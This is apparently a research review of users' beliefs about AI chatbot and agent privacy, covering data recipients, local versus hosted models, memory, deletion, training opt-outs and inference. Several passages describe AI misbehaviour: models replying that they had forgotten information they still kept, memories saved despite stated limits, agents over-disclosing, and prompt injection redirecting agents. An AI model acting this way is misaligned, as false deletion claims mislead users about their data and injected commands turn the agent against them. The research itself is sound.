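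The task also differed between the two chatbots. Gemini appeared to make the booking inside the chat. ChatGPT could not book a hotel even with the Expedia plugin, so it gave participants a link to finish booking on Expedia's own website. According to the paper, both chatbots would ask for a name and credit card details when prompted to book. Yet six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it had not asked them for anything sensitive. If their sessions went that way, they could reasonably worry more about Gemini, whatever they believed about OpenAI, because Gemini asked for their card number while ChatGPT sent them to a website they knew.

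The yes-or-no measure of concern is also crude. The healthcare worker who said she probably wouldn't mind giving Gemini her payment details still counts as worried about Gemini, presumably because she expected AI companies to eventually use people's data for advertising.

To separate these causes, researchers would need to change only the booking service and keep the chatbot and the final step the same. Some participants would get the provider's own service, some a famous outside company, and some an unknown one. If people worried less about the unknown company than about the provider's own service, then using an outside company would itself reduce worry. If only the famous company reassured them, the brand would be the better explanation.

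The products have changed since these sessions. Google renamed its chatbot from Bard to Gemini partway through the research, and OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's plugins with Actions. By the time Wang and colleagues submitted their paper, both chatbots had stopped asking for financial information. Some participants had held back simply because booking through a chatbot felt new, and a salesman said he would be "a follower" once many people did it.

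The higher trust in ChatGPT may therefore not carry over to current agents. That session felt safe partly because it handed the participant over to a familiar website, where they would take the last step themselves. An agent such as Muse can make a deal in the user's name, which removes that step. The omission of the provider seems more likely to carry over, because an agent also shows its user the website it is working on and not the servers where the model runs.

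### How far the data travels

The hotel study was about who receives the data. *Privacy across the boundary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked people in China how risky it feels for data to travel different distances from a home assistant, a device such as Amazon's Alexa or Baidu's Xiaodu that plays music, answers questions and places orders. This study, which is separate from the PrivWeb interviews, began with six focus groups totalling 21 people, who mentioned the distance data travels more often than any other factor. It then surveyed 412 people and interviewed 40 of them. About 80% of the respondents had a bachelor's degree, and most were between 26 and 45.

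The survey covered 72 combinations of a function and a kind of data, such as calling a taxi and location data. Each respondent saw about half of them and rated the privacy risk of each from 1 (lowest) to 7 (highest) under different conditions. Some conditions differed in how far the data traveled, and others in which companies received it.

| What happens to the data | Average perceived risk |
| --- | --- |
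| It stays on the device | 4.59 |
| It travels within the home network | 4.55 |
| It travels over the internet to an outside server | 4.89 |
| The assistant's provider receives it | 4.66 |
| Other companies receive it | 4.85 |

The rating barely changed when data moved within the home, but it rose when data left the home. Comments from the interviews may explain the increase. One person disliked the idea that private conversations might end up "on some random server somewhere", and another felt in control inside the home but not beyond it.

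Zhang and colleagues write that perceived risk "surged" at this boundary, but it rose by only a third of a point on a seven-point scale. Respondents rated the risk above the midpoint even for data that never left the device. They also agreed less than the averages suggest. Within each category of function, such as health or entertainment, most people ranked the three distances in the same order. But when the researchers pooled all the categories, their measure of agreement, which runs from 0 to 1, fell to 0.160, which they call weak.

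The reason for sending the data also mattered. Sending account data out of the home to view a map raised the perceived risk by 0.56, while sending a location to call a taxi raised it by only 0.28. A taxi can't come without a location, and one interviewee described this as an "agreed-upon exchange". The two examples involve different kinds of data, so necessity may not explain the whole gap.

When the survey stated that the assistant encrypted the data, respondents rated sending it over the internet about as risky as sending it within the home. This kind of encryption stops outsiders from reading data in transit, but the company that receives the data can normally decrypt it. Some interviewees understood this and pointed out that encryption doesn't limit what the recipient does with the data afterwards. When an agent's model runs on a provider's servers, the provider is the recipient, so a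 user who takes "encrypted" to mean that the provider can't read the data would usually be mistaken.

Respondents considered other companies riskier than the assistant's own provider, which seems to contradict the hotel study. One interviewee compared sharing data with these companies to "hiring a bodyguard who then invites strangers into your house." But the survey didn't name the other companies, and people described them as strangers. The American participants knew Expedia, and it was doing a job they had asked for. Both results would make sense if people object mainly to recipients they can't identify or whose role they don't understand. This is only a guess, because the studies also differ in country, device and method.

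The survey told respondents where the data went before asking how they felt about it, so the ratings don't show where people expect their data to go. One interviewee said they had never considered that an assistant might need to see past orders, and so had never seen a risk in it. Similarly, a person might object to having their messages sent to a distant server but still use an agent that sends them there, because they haven't thought about where the messages go.

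### Does an agent on the user's own machine keep data at home?

When OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install themselves, runs on a user's own computer, the user may naturally assume that the data stays there too. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* accepts that this arrangement can ease some worries about a central provider's data practices, but argues that where an agent runs does not by itself determine how private it is.

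An agent has two main parts, which often run in different places. One is the language model, such as GPT, Claude or Gemini, which often runs on a company's servers. The other is the software that connects the model to prompts and tools, which *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) calls the harness. The harness often runs on the user's machine and can open local files. A user who says that their agent runs locally may therefore be right only about the harness.

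Suppose someone messages OpenClaw through Telegram and asks it to find a dentist's bill on their laptop and email it to their insurer. Telegram carries the request to the harness, which puts it into a prompt, perhaps with saved notes about the user, and sends the prompt to the company that hosts the model. The model replies with an instruction to search a folder. The harness runs the search on the laptop, then sends the file names to the company so that the model can pick one. If the model needs to check the bill, the harness sends the bill's text to the company too. Finally, the harness sends the email, which passes through the user's email service to the insurer.

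The model company may now know the request, the names of several files and which treatment the user had, even though the agent ran entirely on the laptop. Files that the harness didn't open stayed private, as did any text it handled without putting it into a prompt. Where the model runs therefore matters at least as much as where the agent runs.

| Where the parts run | What the model's host receives | Who else may receive data |
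| --- | --- | --- |
| Harness and model on a provider's servers | Whatever the agent reads | Websites, chat apps, email services and the people the agent contacts |
| Harness on the user's machine, model on a company's servers | The request, and any file text, screenshots, search results or saved notes that the harness puts into a prompt | The same |
| Harness and model on the user's machine | Nothing, because there is no outside host | The same |

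Even the last arrangement doesn't keep all data local. OpenClaw can take requests through WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack and other services, which then carry part of the conversation. Its plugins, add-ons that often come from other developers, run in the same process as OpenClaw's central component, without a protective barrier. A plugin that organizes files may therefore be able to access saved notes and connected accounts, and the user would find it hard to judge in advance what it will access.

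No survey among these sources directly measures how many people think a locally run agent is private. The closest evidence is in *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which collected Reddit posts and comments about OpenClaw from the end of January to late April 2026 and used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to select those that described the poster's own experience. The model labeled each of the resulting 73,093 posts with the main human value at stake, such as autonomy, affordability or privacy, and with whether the agent had supported that value.

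About a tenth of the posts, roughly 7,200, concerned what the agent could reach and who controlled that access. People wrote much more about whether OpenClaw worked, what it could do alone and what it cost. In the posts about access, the agent supported the value at stake in 44.4% of cases. The people who wrote these posts mostly described the risk as access they had already granted rather than harm they had suffered.

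Some posts come close to the belief that local means private. Ma and colleagues quote "Local-first control (your data stays yours)" as an example of data sovereignty, by which they mean a person's authority over how their data is stored, processed and transferred. The phrase reads like a slogan and doesn't show where the poster's model ran. If it ran on a company's servers, the claim was at best partly true.

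Other users understood the difference. One planned to use "my local inference models for internal stuff only", which means keeping sensitive work on models that run on their own equipment and presumably sending the rest elsewhere. This person focused on where the model runs, which has the most effect on what a provider receives.

Another user did the reverse and installed OpenClaw on Lightsail, Amazon's server rental service, "to avoid it having access to my files." Both choices make sense because they protect against different recipients. With a local model, the data doesn't go to an AI company, but an agent on the same computer may still be able to read every file. Moving the agent to a rented server keeps it away from those files, but anything the user gives it is then on someone else's machine.

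A local setup also doesn't prove that its owner cares about privacy. One user moved everything to local models because OpenClaw cost too much to run on hosted models, where companies charge for each use.

These posts can show which ideas circulate among OpenClaw's early users, but not how common those ideas are. Ma and colleagues could not link posts to authors, so one enthusiastic person may have written dozens of them. People who install an agent in its first months and discuss it on Reddit probably know more about where models run than later users will. The automatic labels were also less reliable for rare values than for common ones.

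Running an agent at home can expose data in new ways. One Reddit user warned that OpenClaw's default settings let anyone who found the computer's internet address take full control of the agent. An owner who thinks data is safe on a home computer might not check those settings.

Users also can't easily test their beliefs by watching the agent. Someone who asks for a summary of recent messages gets the same summary whether or not any of the messages left the computer. OpenClaw has settings that restrict its tools, require approval for some actions and summarize what is in its context, but *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* judges that these mostly help whoever configures the system.

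## What do users think is stored, remembered or used for training?

Data can remain in several places after an agent finishes a task, and a user who wants to remove it has to know about all of them. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page from October 2026, says that deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that ChatGPT saved from it, and that deleting the memory leaves the chat in place. To remove a single fact, a user may have to check saved memories, a memory summary, regular and archived chats, files and connected apps.

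### Four kinds of storage

People use the word "remember" for all four of the kinds of storage in this table.

| Kind of storage | What it holds | How it affects later answers | What the user can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current conversation | The messages so far and whatever the agent has read during the task | The software sends it to the model again at each step | Start a new conversation, though the old one usually stays in the chat history |
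| Chat history | Transcripts of earlier conversations | The user reopens one, or a memory feature draws on it | Delete the chat |
| Agent memory | Short facts about the user, or a summary | The software adds relevant parts to the prompt in later conversations | Delete the entry and the chats or files it came from |
| Training data | Conversations that the provider uses to improve its models | Training changes the model itself | Opt out, which stops future use but does not undo past training |

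Agent memory and training are easy to confuse because both can make a later answer reflect something the user said earlier. When an agent saves a memory, the software stores some text and adds it to that user's prompts when it seems relevant, without changing the model. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so it affects everyone who uses the model. A model can also memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them for a stranger.

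The four kinds are also connected. ChatGPT builds memories from past chats, and OpenAI may use both the chats and the memories from personal accounts for training if the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on.

### How an agent saves a fact and brings it back

Many agents have a retrieval-based memory, in which software searches a store of saved facts and gives the model the ones that fit the current request. *Forget the Lineage* (2026), which proposes a way to erase such memories properly, describes the steps that memory software like mem0 follows.

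Suppose in March a user asks an agent to find a hotel in Lisbon and adds, "I had knee surgery last month, so no stairs." The software searches the memory store and finds nothing related. The model works on the request and also writes a short fact, "User had knee surgery in February and avoids stairs." The software converts this sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the sentence and the embedding.

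In June, the user starts a new conversation and asks for a restaurant that is easy to get into. The software converts this request into an embedding *q* and compares it with the embedding *m* of each stored memory, often by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *m*) = (*q* · *m*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*m*‖)

The closer the result is to 1, the more alike the two meanings are. If the knee surgery is among the best matches, the software adds it to the prompt, and the model picks a restaurant on the ground floor even though the user hasn't mentioned the knee since March. The model may also write a new memory, "User prefers restaurants without stairs."

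Deleting the March chat leaves both memories in place. Deleting the entry about surgery leaves the restaurant preference, which still suggests a mobility problem. Derived memories like this are common. In a test on long conversations, *Forget the Lineage* counted 967 memories that the model wrote from 2,795 turns, or about one for every three turns.

### What people thought about training in 2023

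Users had beliefs about training before ChatGPT had a memory feature. For *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2024), Zhang, Yao and colleagues interviewed 19 ChatGPT users in 2023, the year before OpenAI launched the feature. Wang and colleagues drew on this study for their work on hotel bookings.

Eight participants thought the system used their input as a quality indicator to judge whether an answer had satisfied them, then reused or imitated the good answers. Ten thought their input was training data that could influence future responses, and one gave no clear answer.

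Two of the ten believed that the training improved a personal model that only they used. One had noticed ChatGPT's responses getting much better within a conversation. She had probably mistaken ChatGPT's use of her earlier messages in that conversation for training. The other was reluctant to share her account in case someone else's messages spoiled her model.

These beliefs affected which risks people could imagine. One person who thought of input as a quality indicator couldn't see how a zip code in her prompt could play any part in future responses. Only three of the 19 brought up memorization before the interviewers did. One of them had seen something like it when he typed a classmate's name and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, filled in the classmate's school ID. After the interviewers explained memorization to the other 16, most were still unconcerned, but four were surprised and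 more worried.

Fourteen participants didn't know they could opt out of training. The easiest opt-out setting to find also turned off chat history, so people couldn't use it and still save their conversations. A separate form let them opt out and keep their history, but OpenAI had put the link in a help article, and none of the participants found it. One participant, who wanted to keep her history, said that providing data for training felt "like something mandatory." Combining chat history and training in one setting probably made it harder for users to tell them apart.

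### Four beliefs about memory

In a separate study, *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked 18 people in China about ChatGPT's memory. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means looking up stored text and adding it to the prompt.) The participants were 19 to 27 years old, and many were students in engineering, design or the sciences. The researchers found four beliefs but don't report how many people held each.

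Some participants thought that memory lasts for one conversation. One said that it "exists in the same dialogue, but not across dialogues." People with this belief start a new chat to reset ChatGPT, for example when it keeps following a flawed instruction. A new chat clears the current conversation, but ChatGPT can still draw on any saved memories. Zhang and colleagues argue that this belief gives people a false sense of security and makes them more likely to disclose sensitive data. That is plausible, but the participant quoted above also reported withholding personal data, saying, "I filter out significant personal data without entering." The belief was correct for ChatGPT until 2024 and may still be roughly right for someone who has turned memory off.

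Others thought that memory is a form of training. One participant wondered whether ChatGPT relabeled old chats and put them into the model, and worried that it had been using data for training "from the very beginning." Someone who believes this has little reason to clean up their saved memories, because they would think the information is already in the model. They could protect it only by keeping it out of the chat. Participants kept unpublished papers and core research to themselves, although the study doesn't link this to any particular belief.

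A third group, often people with some technical background, thought the model actively summarized conversations to form its memory. One described a model that does its own analysis, extracts the points it needs and puts them in a separate "memory". This is close to how retrieval-based memory works. People in this group responded differently to the idea. One erased identifying details before sharing text and rejected the memory feature. Another liked the idea of a system "like someone who knows you."

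Many participants said they didn't know how memory worked, and one was unsure whether ChatGPT had it. Even an AI researcher in the group had never used the feature. People who are unsure may leave the settings alone, as did one participant who had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Others were generally cautious about what they shared. One who said "I don't know how it works" kept political views private, and another who misunderstood the feature withheld a permanent home address.

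People with at least three of the four beliefs therefore held back or removed sensitive details. The beliefs probably matter more once someone has shared data, because they determine whether the person thinks of starting a new chat, deleting a memory or doing nothing.

More recent interviews suggest that many users now know ChatGPT can remember things between conversations, but not necessarily what it has remembered. For *Biased or Personalized?*, Entezami and Endres (2026) interviewed 20 people, recruited from a large US university, who had used ChatGPT for at least a year. Fifteen knew that information could carry over between conversations, and 12 knew of features such as Memory or Temporary Chat. Fourteen had saved memories and looked through them during the study. They mostly found these accurate, though some were outdated or came from one-off conversations. One participant found that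 ChatGPT had saved his date of birth, called it "the only scary thing" and planned to delete it.

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers?

In June 2026, OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* described saved memories as details "you have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember." Two audits of donated data suggest that users explicitly asked for few of these memories.

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) studied ChatGPT histories that people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan donated in February 2026. The data contained 7,051 memory updates from 766 users. The researchers attributed 95.36% of the updates to ChatGPT extracting information automatically and 4.64%, about 327, to users requesting them.

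To get these figures, the researchers searched the user's message just before each update for phrases such as "remember this" and "save to memory", with equivalents in Portuguese, Hindi and Urdu. They also accepted near matches, to catch typos and different spellings. They measured similarity by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. For example, "remeber this" is one letter short of the 13-character phrase "remember this", so a common version of the measure gives a similarity of 1 − 1/13, or about 92%. The researchers counted anything at or above 80% as a request. They had checked 200 messages by hand and found that a lower threshold also caught questions like "do you remember the news?", while a higher one missed obvious typos.

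This method searches for listed phrases, so it may miss a lasting request such as "from now on, answer me in Portuguese." It also checks only one message, so if someone begins a chat by asking ChatGPT to keep track of everything they say, most of the resulting memories count as automatic. The listed languages don't include Hausa or any other Nigerian language. The method can also overcount requests, because people can write "remember" for other reasons. Still, requests would make up half of the updates only if the method had missed almost ten for each one it found.

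The other audit, Dash, Wu and colleagues' *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), covered 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe. It found 2,050 memories in 65 of their accounts. Only 84 memories (4%) followed a detected request. Those requests came from 25 people, so about 40 people had memories without any detected request. Dash and colleagues also searched for trigger words, such as "remember", "store" and "forget", so both audits can miss some of the same requests. Their close agreement shows that the pattern holds in very different countries, but it does little to confirm the method.

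Users may still notice automatic memory updates, and may welcome them. Someone who mentions being vegetarian may be glad not to have to repeat it. ChatGPT can display a notice when it updates its memory. The notice didn't always appear in Zaman and Hoque's own tests, and they couldn't tell from the donated files how often users saw one.

Zaman and Hoque see a stark gap between these results and OpenAI's promise that users control what ChatGPT remembers. But Dash and colleagues point out that OpenAI's documentation also stated that ChatGPT might save useful details without being asked, so users could form opposite expectations depending on which passage they had read. The conflict is clearer for sensitive information. OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT not to save such information proactively, but Dash and colleagues found health information in ChatGPT's saved memories for 35% of their participants.

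The audits' results show that someone who thinks "it remembers only what I tell it to remember" would usually have been wrong. Neither audit asked the donors what they expected to find, so the results don't show how many people think this.

### What users can see now

ChatGPT's memory has changed since people donated this data. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the company introduced saved memories in April 2024 and a year later added "dreaming", a background process that builds memories from the chat history without the user asking. In June 2026, OpenAI began rolling out a new system based on dreaming that also revises memories over time. For example, it can change "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" after the trip.

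Zaman and Hoque report that by September the older list of individual memories was no longer the default, although users could switch back to it. The new system shows users a summary instead. As far as the researchers could tell, the data export no longer contained memory entries either, so others would struggle to repeat the two audits on the new system.

OpenAI acknowledges that the summary doesn't contain everything ChatGPT can draw on. The summary also has a "Don't mention this again" option, which makes ChatGPT less likely to bring up a topic but deletes nothing. If ChatGPT stops mentioning the topic, a user could easily assume the information is gone.

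In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) tested how much of the stored information users can see. In June and July 2026, they chatted with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and the companion chatbot Replika as two fictional people with unusual, invented details. These details were unlikely to come from training data or chance, so any that appeared in a later session had probably come from the account's stored data. On average, the memory visible to users contained about 20% less than the systems had stored. The figure is rough because the test used only two fictional users, but it suggests that people shouldn't treat the visible list as complete.

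### What people expect from deletion

Many people think about storage only after they have shared something. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, collected 179 such incidents from 146 US users who had wanted an AI system to forget something. These users had three main options: turn memory off and lose its benefits, find and delete the unwanted item, or use a temporary chat, which stays out of memory. They had to choose a temporary chat at the start, so it didn't help those who had second thoughts partway through a conversation.

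For *Hoovered up as a data point* (2025), Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues surveyed 211 people in the UK who used chatbots at least monthly. The researchers showed them an unbranded settings page and asked when, if ever, certain things would happen after they pressed "Delete all chats".

| Expected result | Immediately | Within days | Later | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The provider permanently deletes the chats | 76.4% | 11.8% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
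| The model loses the patterns it learned from them | 31.8% | 11.4% | 9.4% | 47.4% |

Most respondents expected deleted chats to be erased sooner than they were, since OpenAI's standard practice was to keep them for 30 days. That mistake is fairly harmless unless someone needs the data gone at once. Just over half made the more serious mistake of thinking that deleting their chats would eventually remove what the model had learned from them, which no major provider could do at scale. Respondents gave similar answers about deleting a whole account.

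This seems to contradict another result from the same survey, in which 98.1% of respondents said information could stay in a model after someone deletes the original. They may have believed that this could happen in general but that a button marked "Delete" would prevent it. The wording of the question may also have affected their answers, so the 47.4% who chose "never" shouldn't be read as the share of people who understand memorization.

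A correct belief about how chats are stored can become outdated. For part of 2025, a US federal court order required OpenAI to keep chats that consumers had deleted, according to *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (2025). During that time, users who thought OpenAI kept everything were closer to the truth than those who had read about its 30-day deletion policy.

In interviews for *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026), some women who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health assumed that sending a prompt like "Delete" would remove their data. ChatGPT users can ask it to forget a saved memory, but this doesn't remove the original conversation. A chatbot's reply is also poor evidence that it has deleted anything. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (Ohrimenko, 2026) found that language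 models with long-term memory failed to delete information on request, even when they replied that they had forgotten it.

Other users doubt that deletion works. One of the Chinese interviewees, who gave the most detailed account of how memory works, could delete a memory in the app but was "skeptical whether it will be deleted from their database." A participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors, and Needs?* (2026) wanted independent proof that companies deleted conversations as promised. Tests by Jarin and colleagues give these doubts some support. After they deleted everything they could from their test accounts, all five systems still revealed some of the invented details, though far fewer than before.

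### What people expect from opting out of training

Malki and colleagues also asked what would happen if a user turned off training. Just over half (54%) correctly answered that the provider would stop training on the user's data but the model would keep what it had already learned. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had already learned from that data, and 10% thought the provider would keep training on it.

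The 36% who think they can undo the training whenever they like may see no harm in waiting, and the 10% have no reason to change the setting. Users may understand less than these figures suggest, because the survey began with a short definition of model training. The researchers added it after some people in a pilot study didn't know the term.

Few respondents had acted on their beliefs. Only 7.1% had opted out of training, compared with 31.3% who had deleted chat history. Just 28.9% had heard of the opt-out, and most of those hadn't used it. Training on chat history also caused the least concern of the ten scenarios in the survey, with 73.9% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Malki and colleagues suspect that people pictured a company improving its app in some general way, not a model that might repeat their words.

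Since 2023, some users have been unsure whether their conversations train only their own version of a chatbot or a model that everyone uses. Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) found this confusion in *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, when they showed people several privacy controls, including a training opt-out. One participant said they didn't know enough about training "to make an informed decision on this." Of the people who saw the opt-out, 14% had used such an opt-out in earlier emotional conversations.

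What users correctly believe about their data can also become outdated when a company changes its policy. Anthropic previously didn't train on consumers' chats without their consent. In September 2025, it began training on them unless users opted out, and extended storage from 30 days to five years for those who didn't opt out.

### From chatbots to agents

Nearly all of this evidence is about chatbots. Jarin and colleagues call the five systems they tested "commercial AI agents", but tested them mostly through conversation. None of these studies asked people what they thought an agent kept from the files, pages or messages it read for them.

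Users probably confuse the kinds of storage in agents too, because agents have all four and often belong to the same accounts as chatbots. ChatGPT's memory, for example, can use files and content from connected apps such as Gmail. Someone who thinks that this memory lasts for only one conversation, or that deleting a chat deletes everything that came from it, is likely to make the same mistake when ChatGPT works as an agent.

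The figures from the memory audits are less likely to apply to agents. Both audits traced each memory to a message the user had typed, but an agent can also save facts from an email its user has never opened, and some may be about other people. If agents do this, the share of memories that users request could be even lower than in the audits, though none of these studies measured it. Holding back sensitive details, the most common precaution in the interviews, also works less well when the agent can find those details itself.

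Agents also leave more data for users to delete. Disconnecting Gmail from ChatGPT stops it from reading the account in the future, but past conversations that used the emails remain. Separate retention periods can also apply, as they do for OpenAI's cloud browser. Running the memory software oneself doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Forget the Lineage* examined mem0's code and found that the software copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table, where the user would have to find it and delete it again.

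## Which privacy risks do users see, and which do they miss?

People who don't know what an agent reads or keeps may still have specific fears about it. The fullest list of these fears comes from the PrivWeb interviews, in which Zhang and colleagues asked 15 experienced users in China about agents that operate a screen.

Most of the fears were about collection. Interviewees thought an agent might take personal data directly, pick it up by accident, take more than it needed or take it without permission. Zhang and colleagues list ten people under direct collection and five under inference, but they apply these labels loosely. The remark they quote to illustrate inference is about Ctrip gathering data, while the worry about estimating someone's economic status appears under another heading.

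Some users also worried about what would happen to their data later. One wondered whether a company would reuse a screenshot, "either multiple times or for other purposes." Some expected companies to share data with third parties without consent, and one thought it "could very well be sold."

Interviewees also expected agents to make mistakes. An agent might make something up, or operate the screen so imprecisely that it exposes something private. One interviewee imagined an attacker taking control of the browser, getting into the user's email and sending the account name and password elsewhere. OpenClaw users had similar fears about access. One Reddit post that Ma and colleagues collected called system-level access "a security minefield."

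### Which of these risks come from the agent?

Zhang and colleagues discuss all these fears as "AI-specific vulnerabilities", but people faced many of them long before AI agents existed. One way to sort them is by whether each risk would remain if the user did the same task without an agent.

| Risk | If the user did the errand by hand | What an agent adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct or excessive collection | Websites and apps could still record more than they need | The agent decides what to read, and its provider usually receives it |
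| Inference | Shops and advertisers could still estimate income or interests | A language model can draw conclusions from ordinary text and combine what it reads in different places |
| Reuse and sale | Any company that holds the data could still reuse or sell it | One more company holds data, and often more of it |
| Errors and hallucinations | The user could still email the wrong person | Software makes the mistake in the user's name, perhaps before the user sees it |
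| Takeover by an attacker | Malware or a stolen password could still give an attacker access | Text on a web page may be enough to redirect the agent |

Of the risks in the table, reuse and sale of data are the least specific to agents, and errors made in the user's name are the most specific. The other three are harder to classify. For example, websites collected too much data before agents existed, but unlike an agent, a website can't decide to look through a user's old messages.

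Inference is also an old practice that agents could extend. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* lists combining information from different contexts among the new risks of such agents, along with concentrated access, lasting storage and plugins from outside developers. A pharmacy has a record of what a customer bought there. An agent with access to email, a calendar and bank statements could connect that purchase to a clinic appointment and a missed week of work.

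Whether an agent adds to the risk of takeover depends on the attacker's method. An attacker who already controls the browser, as the interviewee imagined, is a danger with or without an agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user. A person reading the same page or email would probably ignore them.

None of the interviewees' quoted remarks describes the failure researchers have measured most often, in which an agent works normally but gives accurate information to the wrong person.

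### How well do people estimate what a model can infer?

*Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people can predict what a language model will infer about a writer. (This is not the Wang team that studied hotel bookings.) In June and July 2025, the researchers surveyed 240 US adults, more than four in ten of whom had a professional degree or a doctorate. Each participant read four short, invented online comments and rated how likely a language model was to work out each of eight facts about the writer: age, sex, location, place of birth, education, income, occupation and relationship status. The researchers had tried to choose comments that revealed only one of the eight, but didn't tell participants this.

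Participants spotted the revealed fact 48% of the time. Someone answering at random would have done so 40% of the time, because two of the five answers, "likely" and "very likely", counted as spotting it. Participants did best with location, at 67%, and worst with occupation, at 21%. 8% of them spotted all four facts, and 14% missed all four. Frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

People also thought models could infer facts that the researchers had marked as not inferable. To account for both kinds of error, Wang, Taft and colleagues gave each answer a weighted score:

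score = ½ (*h* + *c*/7)

Here *h* is 1 if the participant spotted the revealed fact and 0 otherwise, and *c* is how many of the other seven they correctly ruled out. The average score was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for random answers. This comparison slightly overstates how well participants did, since answering "unlikely" to everything would score ½ (0 + 1), or 0.50.

Some of the apparent errors may also have been reasonable. In one comment, the writer mentions turning 30 and says that people respected "me driving them around more." The revealed fact was that the writer drove a taxi, so a participant who thought the model could estimate the writer's age would lose credit, even though the comment states an age. Participants often chose age when the revealed fact was occupation, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

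Participants then learned which fact the comment revealed and tried to rewrite the comment to hide it. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% with a simple prompt. Most people paraphrased, which often left the clue in place. For a comment that began "MBA felt right", one participant hid the type of degree by writing about "getting my degree", while another removed "career-wise" but kept "MBA".

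Once they knew what the comments revealed, 44% of participants were at least slightly concerned about all four, and 28% weren't concerned about any. The comments were not about them, so they may have cared less than they would about their own messages. They also knew by then that the survey was about privacy, which may have made them more concerned.

The survey was about text that people give to chatbots. Participants could read the whole comment and still did only slightly better than chance. An agent's user has a harder task, because someone who connects an email account would have to guess what a model could infer from thousands of messages, many of which they have forgotten.

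### What people overlook in an agent's messages

*Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI* (Zhang, Guo and Li, first posted in November 2024) reports the main experiment on unnoticed disclosure, which recruited 300 US adults. Each participant imagined one of six situations, such as giving colleagues a personal update on Slack or answering their mother's question about work. They read invented background material, wrote a message and compared it with one that an agent had written from the same material. The agent's message came from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude Sonnet, Llama 70B or Zephyr, depending on the situation.

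The researchers had chosen messages in which the agent revealed every sensitive item in the material. The update to colleagues, for example, mentioned the user's financial hardship. The researchers did not mention privacy until participants had stated a preference. Participants then saw a list of the sensitive items and rated how harmful it would be to disclose each one.

For each participant, the researchers calculated what share of the items that person considered harmful appeared in a message. Participants' own messages disclosed 15.7% of these items on average. The messages they preferred disclosed 55.0%, assuming that the 48% who chose the agent's message or said both looked good would have sent the agent's version. Counting only people who strictly preferred the agent's message, the figure was 38.4%, still more than twice the rate for people's own messages.

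The averages combine people who behaved very differently. Zhang, Guo and Li sorted all but four participants into six patterns.

| Behavior | Share of participants |
| --- | --- |
| Preferred their own message and gave privacy as a reason | 28.3% |
| Preferred their own message for other reasons, but later saw harm in what the agent disclosed | 12.7% |
| Preferred their own message for other reasons, and saw no harm later either | 7.3% |
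| Accepted the agent's message, but later saw harm in what it disclosed | 21.3% |
| Accepted the agent's message, and saw no harm later either | 19.3% |
| Had disclosed the harmful information in their own message too | 9.7% |

Oversight failed most clearly for the 21.3% who accepted a message and later considered its contents harmful. They were usually careful in their own writing, and many liked the agent's message because it contained more detail. The 12.7% who rejected it for other reasons, often because it didn't sound like them, avoided the disclosure partly by luck, because they might have accepted a message that imitated their style better. People who saw no harm even after reading the list didn't necessarily miss a risk, since they may not have minded the disclosure.

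Participants may have minded less because the information wasn't always about them. They generally considered disclosures of their own finances or travel plans more harmful than a therapist posting about a patient's recovery or an editor revealing details of a forthcoming book. A user may therefore approve a message that the patient would object to.

Before seeing the agent's message, only 15.3% of the 300 participants raised a privacy concern about using such an agent. Twenty-five mentioned that it might reveal something, and 14 were concerned about its access to their data. More participants worried about the agent making mistakes or not sounding like them. The PrivWeb interviewers, by contrast, asked directly about privacy risks, so the fears their participants listed show what experienced users can think of when asked, but not what they usually think about.

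Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment directly with newer agents. Its design could have affected the result in either direction. Participants wrote a message first, which may have made them more careful than people who just open an agent's draft, but the material was invented, which gave them less reason to care. The researchers also excluded 167 of 467 responses, some of them from people who couldn't relate to the situation.

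Related studies suggest that the problem isn't limited to older models or to privacy. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes without any visible sign. When they missed these mistakes, they were often highly confident. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, and recorded 17 instances in which someone overlooked the design because of the agent's pace or the limited view of the screen. Pace is less of a problem for someone checking a written message, who has time to reread it.

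### How often do agents disclose too much?

Zhang, Guo and Li's experiment can't show how often agents reveal sensitive information, because the researchers chose messages that did. In *Capable but Careless*, Goel and Gurevych (2026) used the idea of contextual integrity to test 15 models on 117 everyday tasks in May 2026. Each task involved data from an invented user's apps, such as a to-do list, messages or calendar. The researchers specified which items the agent had to share with the recipient and which it had to leave out. For example, an agent asked to give a manager a status update should mention a client presentation but not a therapy session on the same list.

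The tests cover three ways an agent can leak private data. It may include private items found near the relevant ones, share everything when the request is vague, or send a person information appropriate only for someone else. Sharing even one forbidden item counts as a leak.
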